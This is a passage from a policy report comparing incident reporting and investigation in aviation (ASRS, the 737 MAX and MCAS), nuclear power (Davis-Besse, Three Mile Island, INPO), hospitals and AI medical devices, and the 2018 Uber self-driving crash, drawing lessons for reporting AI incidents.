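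ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in 2023. The total had passed 2.3 million by April 2026. More than half of the 8,846 reports in February 2026 came from airline and air taxi pilots, and only 260 came from mechanics. Because reporting is voluntary, these figures don't measure how often things go wrong. The staff may also struggle to keep up. In an older InvestigateWest article, the system's director said funding had been flat since 1997. At the time of the article, the team fully processed only 20 per cent of reports.

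NASA cannot correct a hazard itself, so it sends alerts to organisations that can. In 2023, for example, it warned the FAA that two charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting, and the FAA arranged a correction. NASA also says ASRS reports considerably influenced the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. It concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

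Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found few reporting systems that combined learning with accountability. They suggest building separate systems for the two purposes, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from reporting their own mistakes. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Overlapping systems can cover some events well, and Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft.

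### The software on the 737 MAX

Most ASRS reports come from people who fly, maintain or direct aircraft, but much of the important information about the 737 MAX was in Boeing's emails and test records. The fullest public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff of the committee wrote it after obtaining about 600,000 pages of records. They are openly critical of Boeing and the FAA, and the documents they quote are stronger evidence than their judgements about motive.

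In 2011, under pressure from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines had to sit higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle gets too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX. When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down in level flight, and could do so repeatedly.

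The first design of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS operate at lower speeds too, because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall.

### What Boeing told the FAA and pilots

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 a group of employees worried that presenting MCAS as new could have a "greater certification and training impact". An entry in Boeing's compliance database read, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost." The group decided to keep the name MCAS inside the company and describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan.

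Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In a letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in September 2020, it pointed out that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name, and had called it new. The committee's staff accept that the FAA received information about MCAS and that MCAS is technically part of Speed Trim, but they object to how the information was provided. An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had given it in fragments to separate groups within the FAA, which made its implications hard to recognise. Boeing had not updated some certification documents after the 2016 redesign, although it says it told regulators about the wider speed range and that FAA staff observed the new version in test flights.

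Information about MCAS was fragmented, and an FAA official agreed to remove the system from the flight crew manual without knowing that Boeing had approved a more powerful version. Boeing's programme leaders approved the redesign at a meeting that began at 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016. At 11:16 a.m., Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed the official to request the removal, on the grounds that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. The committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about the redesign, and a jury later acquitted him of fraud.

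Boeing also could find no record of telling the FAA about a 2012 simulator test in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot described the outcome as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react to this type of failure within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, but no specific rule required it to tell the FAA.

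Other employees had asked the right questions. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. That same month an engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought they were not, except that a pilot might try to counteract the software and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

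Boeing's chief executive later explained that the manual was meant to contain what pilots needed to fly the aircraft, without extra detail about its systems. Leaving out such detail is reasonable in a manual, since pilots cannot memorise every line of software, but it was a poor fit for MCAS because Boeing relied on pilots as the backup if the software failed. In November 2018 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the function and the trained pilot were both "part of the system". The pilots objected that nobody had told them the function existed.

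### The Lion Air crash and the notices that followed

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches to cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain wrote down several of the warnings, but did not mention that the stabiliser had moved or that the crew had used the switches.

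The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The crew had not received the most useful part of the warning from the aircraft's previous crew, whereas in 1974 the warning had failed to pass from one airline to another.

On 6 November, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that a faulty sensor could make the stabiliser push the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time, and that this could start again five seconds after the pilot stopped it. Boeing told pilots to follow the existing runaway stabiliser checklist, which includes the two switches, but did not mention MCAS in the bulletin.

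The bulletin also listed, among the possible signs of trouble, an alert that comes on when the two angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors disagree, followed by the words "if the AOA indicator option is installed". The alert was supposed to work on every 737 MAX, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional display, less than a fifth of the fleet. Boeing had known about this since August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. The bulletin's wording was accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the alert was an optional extra.

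On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive with similar instructions. It warned of a possible crash but named neither MCAS nor the Lion Air accident. The FAA had removed a mention of MCAS from the draft. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, later explained that the role of MCAS had still been unclear, and that a name missing from the manuals could confuse pilots in an emergency. The FAA wanted crews to recognise a runaway stabiliser and respond, without trying to diagnose the software.

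Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who testified for a professional society of human factors researchers, disagreed. She told the committee that a false MCAS activation gives pilots different cues from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so sending them to the checklist for that fault slowed the diagnosis. The directive's long list of symptoms did not help them identify the problem, and the directive required no training. The FAA's argument makes sense for a crew with seconds to act, but airlines, instructors and foreign regulators also read the notice, and they had time to learn how MCAS worked.

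Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for more information, but it did not mention the crash.

### The FAA's estimate of further crashes

In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that if MCAS were left unchanged, there would be more than 15 further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people, even with the emergency directive in force. They expected the fleet to reach 4,800 aircraft and fly for 30 years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which it expected by July 2019.

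Rough arithmetic helps explain that decision. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years of service. Boeing had delivered 387 aircraft by March 2019. Even if all of them had flown for the seven months from December to July, the total would have been only about 226 aircraft-years. On the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash before the fix was therefore about 1 in 40.

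However, those figures assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. If only 90 did, the chance of a crash before July would be about 1 in 5. The 2012 simulator result could not establish the true failure rate, since it concerned one pilot and Boeing had observed a typical reaction time of about four seconds. But the result would have given the FAA a reason to test its most important assumption.

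The FAA has not told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure which of its senior leaders knew about the estimate. The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details. He defended the decision to keep the aircraft flying by saying that its design relied on pilots to intervene. In February 2019 he and his colleagues told two members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

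On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor reading had again set off MCAS. Ethiopian investigators found that the crew had used the two switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the notices instructed, but could not then move the stabiliser by hand. The aircraft's high speed made the hand wheel harder to turn. The crew later restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

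### What people knew, and who they told

When the FAA made its decisions, some of the facts were already in somebody's files, but others were unavailable to anyone. Nobody knew how often airline pilots would fail to control MCAS in a real emergency. Investigators had not yet established how much Lion Air's maintenance and the crew's actions had contributed to the first crash. They later rejected photographs that supposedly documented the sensor repair, because they showed a different aircraft.

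| Fact | Who knew, and since when | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|
| A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS | Boeing, 2012 | The FAA, airlines and pilots, as far as the records show |
| MCAS had become more powerful and worked at lower speeds | Boeing, March 2016 | The FAA official who approved its removal from the manual |
| The sensor disagreement alert did not work on most aircraft | Boeing, August 2017 | The FAA and airlines, until after the Lion Air crash |
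| Cutting power to the stabiliser had saved the previous flight | The Lion Air crew, 28 October 2018 | The crew that crashed the next day |
| More than 15 further crashes were likely without a fix | FAA staff, December 2018 | The public, when the second aircraft crashed |

When asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft, Dickson told the committee that the agency did not know the "root cause" of the Lion Air crash. He later confirmed in writing that the FAA had known that a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down, and had already decided that the software needed to be redesigned. It makes sense for a final report to wait for a complete explanation, but a regulator can remove a hazard once it has identified one necessary condition for the accident.

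The formal investigation could not have closed this gap in time. Indonesia published its final report on 25 October 2019, within the twelve months that Annex 13 recommends but seven months after the second crash. Closing the gap sooner depended on how much information Boeing and the FAA put in their notices.

The committee considers it difficult to know whether Boeing deceived people intentionally or showed poor judgement. Boeing and the FAA both reviewed the certification of MCAS after the Lion Air crash and found no breach of the rules, although the FAA's review was still a draft when the second aircraft crashed and was never finished. If there was no breach, Boeing could comply with the rules without telling the FAA about the test result or repeating its safety analysis after the redesign.

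### What depends on aviation's conditions

CSET and others have proposed transport investigation boards as a model for AI. Parts of the model should carry over easily. An AI company could preserve its agents' transcripts as routinely as aircraft record their flights, and an outside body could control the release of findings while the company's engineers help establish the facts. Other parts depend on conditions that do not exist in AI.

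Airlines fly the same few types of aircraft, so a lesson from one 737 MAX applies to the others. Copies of an AI model are even more alike than aircraft, but customers give them different tools and instructions, and the developer may replace the model within months. A notice about one version could be out of date before an investigation ends. It would also need to explain which part of the problem came from the model and which from the customer's setup.

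Aviation accidents are also easy to count. Crashes are public and airlines know how many flights they have operated, so the FAA could estimate a risk. An AI agent can cross a limit without anybody noticing, and outsiders rarely know how many runs took place. As with ASRS, voluntary reports of AI failures would be more useful for finding new kinds of failure than for measuring how common they are.

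The immunity ASRS offers is valuable because pilots need an FAA licence to work, and the FAA can promise not to suspend it. AI engineers have no such licence and are more likely to fear losing their jobs or exposing their employer to a lawsuit. A regulator cannot remove those fears by waiving its own penalties, so proposals for a safe harbour in AI need to protect against dismissal or legal claims instead.

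Finally, aviation has one regulator in each country with the power to ground an aircraft type. People therefore know where to send warnings, but everyone also depends on that regulator's judgement and information. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash, authorities in other countries grounded the aircraft without waiting for the FAA, which was the last to do so, on 13 March 2019.

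## Nuclear power and medicine: warnings not passed on and reports not acted on

Boeing's engineers discussed the danger of a faulty sensor before airlines flew the 737 MAX, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. The American nuclear industry had made a similar mistake in the 1970s. Thirteen months before an accident wrecked a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, an engineer at a reactor manufacturer described how such an accident could happen and what operators should do to prevent it. After the accident, the industry built a system for sharing lessons among all the country's commercial nuclear plants. Hospitals took aviation as their model and have collected millions of reports, but they have had much more trouble learning from them.

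### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

In the type of reactor used at both plants, water flows past the hot core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser holds a cushion of steam that steadies the pressure, and a relief valve at its top opens if the pressure rises too high.

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the supply of water to a steam generator, which takes heat away from the reactor. The reactor's own water heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened as it should but then failed to close. As water escaped, the pressure fell and water elsewhere in the system began to boil. The steam pushed more water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge there showed a rising level while the reactor was losing water.

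Operators had learned to fear the opposite problem, a pressuriser completely full of water. A full pressuriser has no cushion of steam, so a small change in temperature can cause a damaging jump in pressure. When the Davis-Besse crew saw the water level rise, they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About 20 minutes after the relief valve had stuck, they closed a second valve and stopped the leak.

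The plant suffered no serious damage, partly because it was running at only 9 per cent of full power. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, roughly in proportion to its earlier power. A plant near full power would have had about ten times as much heat to remove.

### Why nobody warned the other plants

Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, both investigated the event. In November 1977 Joseph Kelly, an engineer at the company, proposed telling customers not to shut off the emergency pumps too early. Bert Dunn, a more senior engineer, proposed the same in February 1978. He wrote that if the event had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that it would have uncovered the core and possibly damaged the fuel.

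The department that dealt with customers worried, reasonably, that Dunn's instruction could itself fill the pressuriser. In August 1978 it asked colleagues elsewhere in the company to settle the question, but they had not done so when the accident happened the following March.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) wrote that Dunn's warning "fell between the cracks", and found that others had seen the problem too. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, analysed the misleading combination of a rising level and falling pressure. His work went to both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC, but neither alerted the companies running the plants. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the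 accident, and the manufacturer had not told its customers about that either.

The NRC commissioned a second inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. Its report, *Three Mile Island* (Rogovin and Frampton, 1980), traced the warnings back further, to a relief valve that stuck open at the Beznau plant in Switzerland in 1974. The American company Westinghouse had built the reactor, but because the plant was abroad, American rules did not require a report to the NRC.

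In 1974 there was no channel for passing the United crew's warning about the approach to Dulles to other airlines. Dunn's warning could have been passed on, because his employer could write to every customer and the NRC could write to every plant. But nobody was responsible for turning an engineer's analysis into an instruction by a set date, and one unanswered question stopped the warning.

The NRC also concentrated its reviews on large breaks in the cooling system, although a major government study had already shown that small ones were much more likely and could end just as badly. Anyone who judged the Davis-Besse event by the size of the leak could easily have dismissed it.

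### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island's second reactor, which was running near full power. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve. The light did not show whether the valve had closed, but the operators believed it had. When they saw the level in the pressuriser rise, they cut the emergency flow of water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for more than two hours.

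More than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, and operators had no way to separate the important ones from the rest. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. An operator had complained about the control room after an incident the previous April, but the company had done nothing.

The protective metal around an estimated 90 per cent of the fuel rods failed. Almost all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant, but the President's Commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, even if the owners could repair the reactor.

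The operators' decision to reduce the flow was part of the proximate cause. According to the President's Commission, the core would have survived the stuck valve if they had left the pumps alone. Publishing only that finding would have been a partial disclosure, because the emergency procedure for a stuck valve did not mention that water would keep escaping until somebody closed the second valve. Mike Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse on the day its valve stuck, defends the crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

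Investigators were also lucky with their evidence. Babcock & Wilcox had installed a temporary data recorder when the plant started up and never removed it, and it preserved much of the data investigators needed to reconstruct the accident. The NRC did not require plants to have one.

### What a licensee event report contains

The NRC decided in December 1980 that its rules for reporting operating experience needed a major revision. Since January 1984, every company licensed to run a nuclear power plant has had to follow a single set of rules for licensee event reports. The original deadline was 30 days, but the current rule, published in the eCFR as *Licensee event report system*, allows 60 days from the discovery of the event. A separate rule covers immediate notification of significant events, so companies have time for some analysis before they submit the written report.

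The report must let an engineer who knows nuclear plants, but not this one, understand the whole event. The required contents would have considerably changed an account of what happened at Davis-Besse.

| Required content | What it would have meant for Davis-Besse |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions before the event | The reactor was at only 9 per cent power |
| The cause of each failure or human error, if known | The valve stuck, and the crew relied on a misleading water level |
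| Safety consequences and implications | The same event near full power could have damaged the core |
| Planned corrective actions | New instructions on when to leave the emergency pumps running |
| Earlier similar events at the same plant | Nothing about stuck valves at other plants |
| A person to contact | Someone another plant's engineers could telephone |

For the entry on safety consequences, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensee Event Report System* (1983), which introduced the rule, gave the example of an event at 15 per cent power that could also have happened at 100 per cent. If the results at full power would have been considerably worse, the company must assess and report them. Dunn had done this on his own initiative. Under the 1983 rule, his employer's customer would have had to do it and send the result to the regulator.

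The NRC also wanted the event told from the operator's point of view, including what the operator saw and misunderstood. For each human error, the original rule required the report to cover whether the person had failed to recognise the state of the plant or had made a mistake in following a procedure, and whether the procedure was faulty. The current wording is shorter and requires the causes and circumstances of human performance problems.

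In the entry on earlier events, a company has to mention only those it knows about at the same plant, so a pattern spread across nine plants will appear only if somebody compares their reports.

A plant must report an event that could have prevented a safety system from working, even if it caused no harm and however minor the part that started it. In 1983 the NRC set a low threshold for reporting releases of radioactive material because it judged that even a small release meant a significant breakdown in the plant's controls. Plants don't have to report some less serious failures, such as when a single component breaks but a working backup in the same system could have done its job.

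Companies objected to the extra work. An industry estimate put the burden of reporting every unplanned reactor shutdown at 660 reports a year and about 100 hours per report, or a year's full-time work for about 32 people. The NRC thought this was too high, because plants already had to investigate such shutdowns for their own purposes. A company that investigates properly has already done much of the work of a good report.

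### INPO and its confidential evaluations

In 1979, companies running nuclear plants in the United States founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to exchange lessons themselves rather than leave this to the NRC. Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the country has been a member ever since. The companies had a strong common interest in preventing accidents, because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

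The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) collects reports of events from its members, looks for those that could happen elsewhere, and sends out its analysis. The recommendations in some of its event reports become standards for the whole industry. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants evaluates each plant on site. In its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025), INPO expected members to lend 650 people for short assignments that year, in addition to its roughly 375 permanent and loaned staff.

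The visitors take home what they learn, and the plant receives a score and a list of things to improve. INPO gives its evaluations to the industry's mutual insurer, and the results affect members' premiums. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO can raise it with the company's chief executive, then with its board, and finally suspend the company's membership.

Members may not pass the evaluations to outsiders. INPO officials defended this rule to Congress's auditors, arguing that staff would be less open if their comments might become public (GAO, *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991). INPO also judges plants against a standard well above the legal minimum, so even a safe plant's evaluation lists shortcomings. If newspapers printed that list, the company would defend itself and might aim only to meet the legal requirements.

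INPO is an interested party, but the second argument is somewhat persuasive even for readers who distrust the first. Publishing a company's every shortfall against an ambitious standard would give the company a reason to prefer a lower one.

INPO's plant evaluations are confidential, but the NRC's inspectors at each plant have access to them. As of 1991, the inspectors were instructed not to copy the evaluations or base regulatory action on them. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules that the company has not reported, INPO must make sure the NRC learns of it. Licensee event reports are public, so outsiders can read the facts of an event without seeing INPO's opinion of the plant.

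Even so, GAO found that the public had lost some information. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to send plants a notice about a potential safety problem because INPO had already done so. One case concerned faulty settings on relief valves at three plants. The industry had the warning it needed, but INPO's notices, unlike the NRC's, were not public, so nobody outside the industry could learn that the regulator considered the problem general. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent. The NRC was then issuing about 90 notices a year, so a dozen more over two years would have added little work.

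American plants now perform far better than they did in 1979. INPO reports that the median plant delivers more than 93 per cent of the electricity it could produce. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to this improvement, because regulation, training and equipment also improved over the same period. INPO concedes that its current goal of halving the number of consequential events is proving difficult.

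The system also depends on companies choosing to join, since membership is voluntary. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others were considering it, and an adviser to one said it was too early to commit. A start-up that has never run a reactor may see the costs of membership before the benefits.

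AI developers could form a similar group to share transcripts that none of them would publish. They would need a shared reason to do so, and GAO's dozen missing notices suggest that they would also need a regulator that kept informing everyone outside the group.

### Millions of reports from hospitals

Nuclear power might suggest that safety improves as long as people report more events and share the reports. Medicine is the best counterexample.

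In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine published *To Err Is Human*, which estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. It called for a national mandatory reporting system for serious harm and for voluntary reporting of lesser events. Its supporters pointed to aviation's confidential reporting. Hospitals in many countries set up reporting systems, and by the mid-2010s the one for England and Wales was receiving more than 1.5 million reports a year.

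There was little evidence that this reporting had made patients safer. Few doctors filed reports, and the reports covered only a small share of the harm to patients and mostly described routine events. Falls accounted for about a fifth of the incidents in the English and Welsh system. After 300,000 reports of falls, another is unlikely to teach anyone much, and wards can count falls more accurately in other ways.

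Critics think hospitals copied aviation's reporting systems but not the investigations that made them useful. Airlines and governments had been investigating accidents in detail for decades before they added large reporting systems, so they already had people who knew what to do with a worrying report. Hospitals, which had no such history, built the forms, databases and categories first, and many never added the investigators. Even in aviation, accumulated reports had proved to be of little use without investigators. In 1989 British Airways had 47 four-drawer filing cabinets of old investigations, most of them of interest only to historians.

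As in aviation, the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. Suppose a hospital gives patients the wrong drug 1,000 times in one year and staff report 10 per cent of these errors, making 100 reports. The next year, improvements to the pharmacy reduce the errors to 800, but a campaign persuades staff to report 15 per cent of them, making 120 reports. If managers judge safety by the number of reports, they will punish the improvement, and staff will learn to report less.

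The reports can still be useful. In *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to the critic Carl Macrae, Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens agree that hospitals should not simply aim for more reports. But their group has analysed more than 50,000 written accounts from general practice and other primary care, and argues that careful reading can extract lessons from them. Both sides want people to spend more time thinking about reports and less time counting them.

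### Why hospital investigations end in weak remedies

When hospitals do investigate, they often use root-cause analysis. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr, Waring and colleagues, 2017) describes investigations that end in reminders, training or a revised policy, which are kinds of action that the American hospital guide ranks as weak.

This is partly because the investigators work for the hospital. They may have little training in how people and equipment interact and only a few weeks to finish, and their findings could damage their relationships with colleagues. A recommendation to remind nurses about a procedure upsets few people and costs almost nothing, and the hospital can quickly record it as complete.

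The hospital may also have no control over the condition that matters most. If a nurse confuses two drugs because their vials look alike, the hospital can store the vials on different shelves or tell nurses to read the labels more carefully, but only the manufacturer can redesign the vials. Another hospital might have the same mix-up a month later, do its own analysis and put up a reminder. Each investigation would be reasonable for a single hospital, but the vials would still look alike.

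Peerally and colleagues therefore want hospitals to analyse similar incidents together and to check whether their remedies work. England went further in 2017 and created the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, a national body that could investigate a problem across many hospitals and make recommendations to manufacturers and regulators as well.

### Adverse event reports on AI medical devices

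One of medicine's established reporting systems already covers some AI. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps the reports in a public database. Hospitals have narrower duties, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The database covers mechanical devices such as infusion pumps, as well as software that reads scans.

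*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen, Stern and colleagues, 2025) examined how well this works for roughly 950 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023. The usable sample contained 823 devices and 943 reports, little more than one report per device over as much as 14 years. A handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports.

The other products may not have been safe. Suppose software misses a small tumour on a scan, and the radiologist, who trusts it, misses the tumour too. When another doctor finds the cancer a year later, the hospital may record a late diagnosis without anyone considering the software, and the manufacturer will not hear about it. By contrast, when an infusion pump stops, a nurse knows at once which device failed.

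Many of the reports that did arrive lacked basic information, such as where the event took place. Babic and colleagues also found that the FDA's categories suit AI badly. The form has a category for malfunctions, but AI software can work as designed and still give bad advice, because the patients at a new hospital differ from those in its training data or because medical practice has changed since. To recognise this kind of failure, an analyst needs to know which version was running, what data it was trained on and how the hospital's patients compare with those in that data. Babic and colleagues concluded that the existing system was inadequate for judging whether these devices are safe and effective.

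Collecting more of the same reports would not solve this. An analyst with 10,000 reports of "incorrect result" and no model versions would know that something was wrong, but not whether hospitals should stop using an update or whether the manufacturer should collect different training data.

### From a report to a change

People who file reports do not need to supply all this detail. "A patient received another patient's medicine" is enough to justify an investigation, and a tired nurse who has to fill in a long form may guess or give up. First accounts are often wrong, and the nuclear rules let the NRC demand more information later about complicated events. For AI devices, software could record the version and settings automatically, leaving the doctor to describe what happened to the patient.

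Reading 1.7 million hospital reports at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 180 people full time, and would not include any investigation. Investigating one report in every thousand in depth, at 100 hours each, would take about 106 people. A health service with a limited budget may therefore learn more by asking for reports of particular kinds of event, such as missing emergency equipment, and investigating a few of them properly, while keeping a general category for unexpected events.

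Who may report also matters. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers identified others. Patients are especially likely to notice a failure that appears only after they have gone home.

Staff should ideally help investigate the problems they report, as well as hear what happened to their reports. In many hospitals they report to their own manager, who may be responsible for the staffing or equipment that caused the problem. Airlines more often use a separate safety team that answers to the board. Such a team can ask the person who reported a fault to help work out a solution, then share it with other departments. Without such a team, a competent nurse may fix a problem on one ward and never mention it, so the other wards remain at risk.

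Finally, the people who understand a problem need enough authority to get it fixed, or access to someone who has it. Davis-Besse had a second serious failure in the mid-1980s, in the system that supplies water to its steam generators. According to GAO, the NRC had identified a weakness in the system in 1979 and recommended that the plant install a third backup pump, but then gave the company time to study alternatives. NRC inspectors who reviewed the plant's management in the summer of 1984 did not foresee the breakdown. The company had still not installed the pump when a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the whole system.

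## Automated driving: the Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023

A self-driving car that hits someone leaves a much better record than software that misreads a medical scan, because the car's computers store what its sensors detected and how its software responded. After a misread scan, the hospital may never learn that the software played a part. When an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, Uber gave its data to the NTSB, which published a second-by-second account. After a robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023, its operator Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), told reporters that the car had stopped immediately.

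### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any pedestrian crossing. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software was approaching at 44 miles per hour, with one employee in the driver's seat. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her as she crossed.

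| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
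| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her early enough, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A single position does not show which way something is moving, so the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a new history, it predicted that she would follow the traffic lane, although she was walking across it.

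The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber's design did not count crossing away from a marked crossing as a likely goal for a pedestrian. Uber knew that people did this. Its training course for operators used motorised dummies to imitate them, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians during tests. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

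### Why the car did not brake hard

The software identified a coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have required braking harder than Uber's limit for the software, which was 7 metres per second squared, or about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second. This gave it time to check whether the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over, although no alarm sounded to prompt her.

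Uber added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. The worry was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. Other drivers had already rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in about eighteen months.

After the delay, the software braked as hard as Uber allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. If it was too late for that, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman.

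The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way of choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With its braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy and found that the standard car either avoided it or slowed considerably.

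### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up with one second left. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet computer, but the tablet's records contradicted this. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB concluded that such a driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

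Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Anyone who blamed the crash only on the operator's phone use would respond with measures Uber had already tried, dismissing her and reminding her colleagues to put their phones away.

People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse at it as the machine improves. Uber had made the task harder. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and took notes on the software's behaviour. Uber then installed the tablet, which made note-taking easier, and gave both jobs to the driver so that it could put more cars on the road. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked this operator's.

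The division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 employees, but no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without any experience in doing so. The NTSB listed the division's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their inattention as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there, probably under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

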